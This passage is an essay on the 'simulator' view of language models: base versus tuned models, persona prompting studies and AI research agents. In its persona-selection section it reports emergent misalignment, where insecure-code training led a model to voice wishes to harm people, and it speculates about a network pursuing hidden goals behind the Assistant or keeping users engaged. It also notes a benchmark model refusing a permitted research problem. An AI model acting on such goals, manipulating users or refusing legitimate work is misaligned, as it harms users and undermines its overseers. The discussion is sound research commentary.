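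Steiner thought the simulator framing was no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction, but that it compressed the relevant ideas so people could think bigger thoughts at once. He called it "definitely useful" for prompting base models, and probably useful for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions.

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gave the example of asking a model to program an unusual variant of an algorithm. Knowing that the model predicts tokens doesn't tell you whether the program will work. If you think of the model as an imitator, you can guess that it will probably fail, because it has seen little code like that. But that guess really comes from thinking about the training data. Another researcher made this point, and doubted that the simulator framing adds much. He or she thought people should ask what exactly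 the data contains. A defender replied that the framing does include one important fact about the data, that many different authors wrote it.

Steiner also warned that the framing focuses attention on text written in human roles and may hide more general ways of getting the text you want. A reader of "Simulators" had noticed something similar while experimenting with a raw model. Given what looked like the start of a quotation, the model produced a list of quotations from different people, and it finished a short magazine article with a publication date and a copyright notice. The two labels that fixed Reynolds and McDonell's translation prompt didn't describe a person either, and adding a masterful translator to the prompt made little difference. It therefore makes sense to ask what kind of document would contain the text you want before asking who would write it.

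The 2023 guide for newcomers to cyborgism defends the framing without claiming it is literally true. Language models are too complicated for any short description to capture accurately, so a user must choose between a precise description of the mechanism and a looser one of the overall behaviour. The guide advises using whichever leads to better predictions, which may differ from person to person.

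Researchers could measure whether the simulator framing does this, but nobody in the debate reported a test. They could randomly divide newcomers into three groups and give them equal time. The first would learn the simulator framing, the second would learn about next-token prediction and the contents of the training data, and the third would only practise. Everyone would then predict which prompt in each of several unfamiliar pairs would more often get a usable answer from a particular base model. They would also write their own prompts, and graders who don't know which group wrote them would judge the same number of completions for each. Each group would need to make roughly 400 independent predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%. If the first group did better on tasks that call for a character and worse on the rest, Steiner would be right about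 both the framing's benefit and its drawback.

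## Does the advice still work on instruction-tuned models?

Janus wrote the advice for base models, but most researchers now work with instruction-tuned models such as Claude and ChatGPT, or with agents built on them. A tuned model answers as the same assistant character unless the prompt asks for someone else, so users no longer have to write a document in which a useful answer is the likely continuation. Its answers to a given prompt also vary less, so sampling many of them is less useful.

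### Mode collapse

In late 2022, Janus drew attention to the loss of variety. When asked repeatedly for a random number or an opinion, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer each time, while the original GPT-3's answers varied widely. Janus first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learned that OpenAI hadn't used that method on this model, so other kinds of tuning can evidently have the same effect. The loss was serious for the cyborgists, whose method relies on variety.

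Mode collapse makes curation much less productive. If 100 completions contain only five distinct ideas, the researcher is no more likely to find a good idea than with five independent completions, but still has to read all 100.

Recent measurements support the cyborgists on variety. *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley dissertation by Kang (2026), compared base and tuned models as stand-ins for people in conversation. The base models were better at predicting what people said next, came closer to the way people structure a dialogue, and kept more of the variety in people's words and meanings. The first result is unsurprising, since developers train base models to predict human text. But it means that instructing a chat model to play a user is a poor way to find out what users would say, and Kang blames this practice for many of the failures that other researchers have reported.

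Kang's alternative closely resembles janus's advice. A base model answers an open question such as "Tell me about yourself" many times to produce a collection of life stories. Each story implies an author without listing the author's traits, much as a forum thread implies an expert. A program matches the stories to the demographics of a real survey panel, and the model then answers the survey questions as a continuation of each story. The resulting spread of opinions was closer to that of real respondents in Pew Research Center surveys than the spread from earlier persona methods.

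Kang also describes "tandem models", in which a base model writes several candidate utterances and a tuned model picks the best. This automates the division of labour that the 2023 guide for newcomers recommended. However, the evidence is about how well models resemble ordinary people, and a research assistant doesn't need to reproduce the full range of their mistakes.

Strong base models are also hard to obtain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the base versions of their best models, so outside researchers depend on companies that publish model weights. Meta released a base version of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, DeepSeek released one of V3 later that year, and Moonshot released one of Kimi K2 in 2025. All three are much weaker than the tuned models that researchers use at the end of 2026. They also differ from the GPT-3 that janus knew, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot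 text for a base model to imitate.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah, published *The Persona Selection Model*, an account of tuned models that starts from the same premise as "Simulators" and credits janus, among others. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training, the prediction stage. Post-training, which includes instruction tuning, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter article on the same idea, adds that post-training does not fundamentally change the Assistant's nature as a simulated character.

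nostalgebraist, another writer they credit, had argued in the 2025 essay "the void" that this character began almost empty. Developers asked a base model to predict how an AI assistant would behave before any such assistant existed, and later models filled in the gaps partly from text about earlier ones.

Marks and colleagues treat post-training as evidence about who the Assistant is. Each training example raises the probability of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the rest. This could explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to insert security holes into code without being asked sometimes went on, in unrelated conversations, to express a wish to harm people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of possible Assistants are malicious and that a malicious Assistant is 50 times as likely as the others to write such code. One example would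 then raise the malicious share to about 34%. If the user had asked for insecure code, a helpful Assistant would write it too, so the share should hardly change. In experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts prevented the wider misbehaviour.

A commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, so a model that stayed friendly after the training would also have seemed to fit. Marks replied that the examples look too egregious to be ordinary carelessness, and that the theory predicts only more malice than before, which is what the experiments found. The commenter still has a point, because a prediction made in advance would be much stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards.

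Other evidence comes from inside the networks, where researchers can find patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as secrecy, sarcasm or flattery. Some of these patterns are active when a model reads about people with the trait, and adding them artificially makes the Assistant show it too. The network therefore seems to build the Assistant at least partly from what it learned about other characters. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find reused patterns more easily than new ones, which would make the theory look better supported than it is.

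It is unclear whether the Assistant character accounts for all of a tuned model's goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the network runs the character as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches personas, for example whenever a user seems bored. The system would then act as if it wanted to keep users engaged, although none of its personas had that goal.

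One of their experiments bears directly on simulated researchers. They wrote a user's message in which the user flips a coin to decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose and one it tends to avoid, and they stopped the text just before the result. Sonnet 4.5 assigned an 88% probability to the side that led to the favoured task and 1% to the other. In many variants of the test, its base model usually stayed near 50%. Tuning had changed how the model continued text that wasn't the Assistant's, so a researcher who asks a tuned model to write someone else's words may also get some of the Assistant's leanings.

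### Is the Assistant only a role?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, commented that the persona selection model was a nice summary of cyborgist thinking from about two years earlier, and that it wasn't a very good fit for models with a deliberately trained character. Another reader said that people mostly keep up with cyborgist thinking by talking in person, which makes it hard for outsiders to check what has changed.

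Kulveit (2024) offers an alternative in *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology*, which describes a surface layer of stock responses, a character layer with stable traits and intentions, and beneath them the predictive machinery that models the whole conversation, including the user. Training has made the character part of the model, so it persists when the model plays someone else: "Socrates simulated by Claude is still distinctly Claude-like". In a later review of the post, Kulveit complained that readers kept reading it as a restatement of "Simulators". Kulveit compared the character to a person's everyday self, which has a privileged place among all the characters a brain can imagine.

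*The Artificial Self* (2026) makes a related argument against the persona selection model. People have some idea of who they are, remember what they have done and can reflect on it. This involves inference, but it isn't much like choosing from a fixed set of personalities. The same may be true of an AI with a model of itself.

The three-layer model rests on Kulveit's long experience of talking to Claude, and Kulveit admits that no tools exist to verify it. But it would lead you to expect a result like the coin experiment's. Marks and colleagues think the operating-system view can also accommodate that result, if the Assistant's traits leak into other text. *Models differ in identity propensities* reports a similar impression, formed before its author ran any experiments, that newer models are less willing to take on other identities.

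This suggests that a tuned model will play a hostile reviewer or an eccentric theorist less fully than a base model would. But Kulveit thinks framing still helps in some cases. An unusual or indirect request can avoid the stock phrases that an ordinary question triggers, and a longer conversation gives the model more context for playing the character.

Other critics think personas now matter little. The LessWrong post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, do something other than simulate a persona. That would explain how they beat larger models that lack this training. Its author concedes that Claude has kept a somewhat similar persona through such training. A participant in another LessWrong discussion said the exact wording of a question used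 to matter a lot, but personas no longer make much difference to everyday work with these systems.

### Asking for an expert

In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave users of chat models a version of janus's advice. He recommended asking which people would be good at exploring a topic and what they would say, instead of asking the model what it thinks. He argued that the model hasn't spent time forming an opinion, so a question addressed to "you" gets an answer from whatever personality its tuning happens to imply.

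People assign roles to a model hoping to get more accurate answers, a wider range of ideas, or a particular researcher's likely objections. Evidence about one use is weak evidence about the others, and most of it concerns the quality of answers.

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The questions covered 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each one without a role, as a generic expert in the field, and with specialist roles that a program had selected. In the best-matched version, a second model chose the most suitable role from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5, without being shown which prompt had produced them.

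| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 | 4.390 |
| Generic expert | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 | 4.373 |
| Best-matched role | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 | 4.382 |

With the best-matched role, the answers scored higher for depth and lower for clarity, and they were no more accurate. The overall average, which also includes relevance and up-to-dateness, barely changed. The roles raised the average slightly for requests for advice, from 4.376 to 4.403, and lowered it more for requests for an explanation, from 4.435 to 4.319. An earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, which Xiao and colleagues cite, also found that personas didn't reliably improve answers to factual questions.

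Some of the trade-off may come from the prompts, because Xiao and colleagues wrote their role descriptions to encourage professional terminology. The answers with specialist roles were also much longer, and a model acting as judge may rate an answer as deeper just because it is longer. None of the questions was a research task, and GPT-4o mini is much less capable than current models. Still, the result agrees with the translation test from 2021, in which praising the translator did little once the task was clear. A chat model already treats a question as a request for a good answer, so the role adds less than it would with a base model.

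### Asking for a range of ideas

Karpathy's advice is about getting several perspectives, which an accuracy test doesn't measure. The closest evidence comes from Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*. They gave AI agents the published literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers people published in 2026. The agents ran on six tuned models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 but none of the strongest available.

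Zhong and colleagues gave some of the agents only a description of a field and told them they were researchers in it. These agents' proposals were very repetitive. In automated research, the 2026 papers covered 200 different tasks, while an equal number of proposals from agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 36. When each agent was assigned a topic, the number of tasks rose to 125, and when agents could also read one another's proposals, it reached 192.

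The same pattern appeared in their measure of idea diversity, which falls when a proposal shares its problem, motivation or method with similar proposals. On a scale from 0 to 100, the human-written papers in automated research scored 87.5. Assigning topics raised the score of K2 Horizon, an open-weight model, from 38.4 to 80.3, and that of the smaller Qwen3.8-27B from 18.0 to 59.1.

Telling a tuned model that it is a researcher is therefore a poor way to get variety, and giving each run a different starting point works much better. Zhong and colleagues did not test different personas, so their results don't show whether ten named specialists would do better than ten assigned topics. One reason to run the specialists separately is that when a model writes a whole panel discussion in one answer, an early opinion can pull the later speakers towards it.

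Variety didn't make the ideas much better. Even with assigned topics, the proposals rarely contained the concrete methods that researchers went on to use. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals brought only a small improvement, which levelled off. Eleven reviewers who didn't know the source of each document gave the proposals 50 out of 100 for expected success, against 71 for the human papers. The proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, at 47. The papers had an advantage because people seldom publish ideas that failed, but the low score for the unusual proposals suggests that strangeness isn't a sign of hidden value.

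### Asking for a particular researcher

A researcher might also ask a model what a named colleague would say about a draft. Janus did this with GPT-3's imitation of Paul Christiano, and the cyborgists' Scaffold app did something similar with simulated forum users. These are anecdotes, and neither Xiao and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues tested named people. A fair test would collect real reviews that the model can't have seen, have it predict each reviewer's objections, and check whether naming the reviewer produces more accurate predictions than asking for strong objections from anyone.

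Asking a model to answer as a particular researcher will probably produce modest results. The training data covers a prominent researcher mainly through published positions, so the model will tend to repeat the best-known ones, and the data contains very little about most colleagues. Kang worried about a similar problem with political groups, where a model may give an outsider's stereotype of a group's opinions instead of a member's own. Longer and more consistent life stories reduced the problem in Kang's tests, but a one-line instruction to answer as a certain researcher includes no life story.

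The output also looks like testimony from the person being simulated. If a simulated Christiano rejects a proposal, a researcher can easily remember later, or write down, that Christiano would reject it. An objection's merit doesn't depend on who seems to have made it, so researchers can keep the argument and delete the name. Anyone who needs to know what the real person thinks has to read their work or ask them.

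### Research agents after 2023

*Cyborgism* expected AI research assistants to be good only for narrow tasks until developers gave base models lasting goals and coherence. By late 2026, tuned models could run a series of experiments better than most specialists, at least on problems with a clear score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight unpublished problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resistant to hostile prompts. The model under test chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The coding agent was the same in every trial, and each attempt could use 40 hours on one high-end chip.

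Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits but no AI help in designing experiments. Measured against the best human attempt at each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there were only eight problems, and Opus 5.5 refused one of them. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, the leading model when *Cyborgism*'s proposals were new, scored 0.03 on the same scale, so the low opinion of assistants in *Cyborgism* was reasonable at the time.

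The comparison leaves out much of what the cyborgists wanted help with. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, so the test doesn't measure the ability to find one worth solving. They also supplied a quick and reliable way to score each attempt. When they withheld the scoring method for four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for any component not already in the literature and found none. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the lack of new components may reflect the kind of problem as much as the models.

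In one variation, which recalls janus's advice to set up a process, Jaffe and Sherburn did not let Opus 5.0 sit idle between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to write numerical predictions before seeing results and to list the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Its estimated efficiency rose by 38% and its cost by 53%, but the uncertainty in the efficiency estimate was large enough to include no gain. The models still had a weakness that a careful supervisor could correct. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, whereas the best human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that.
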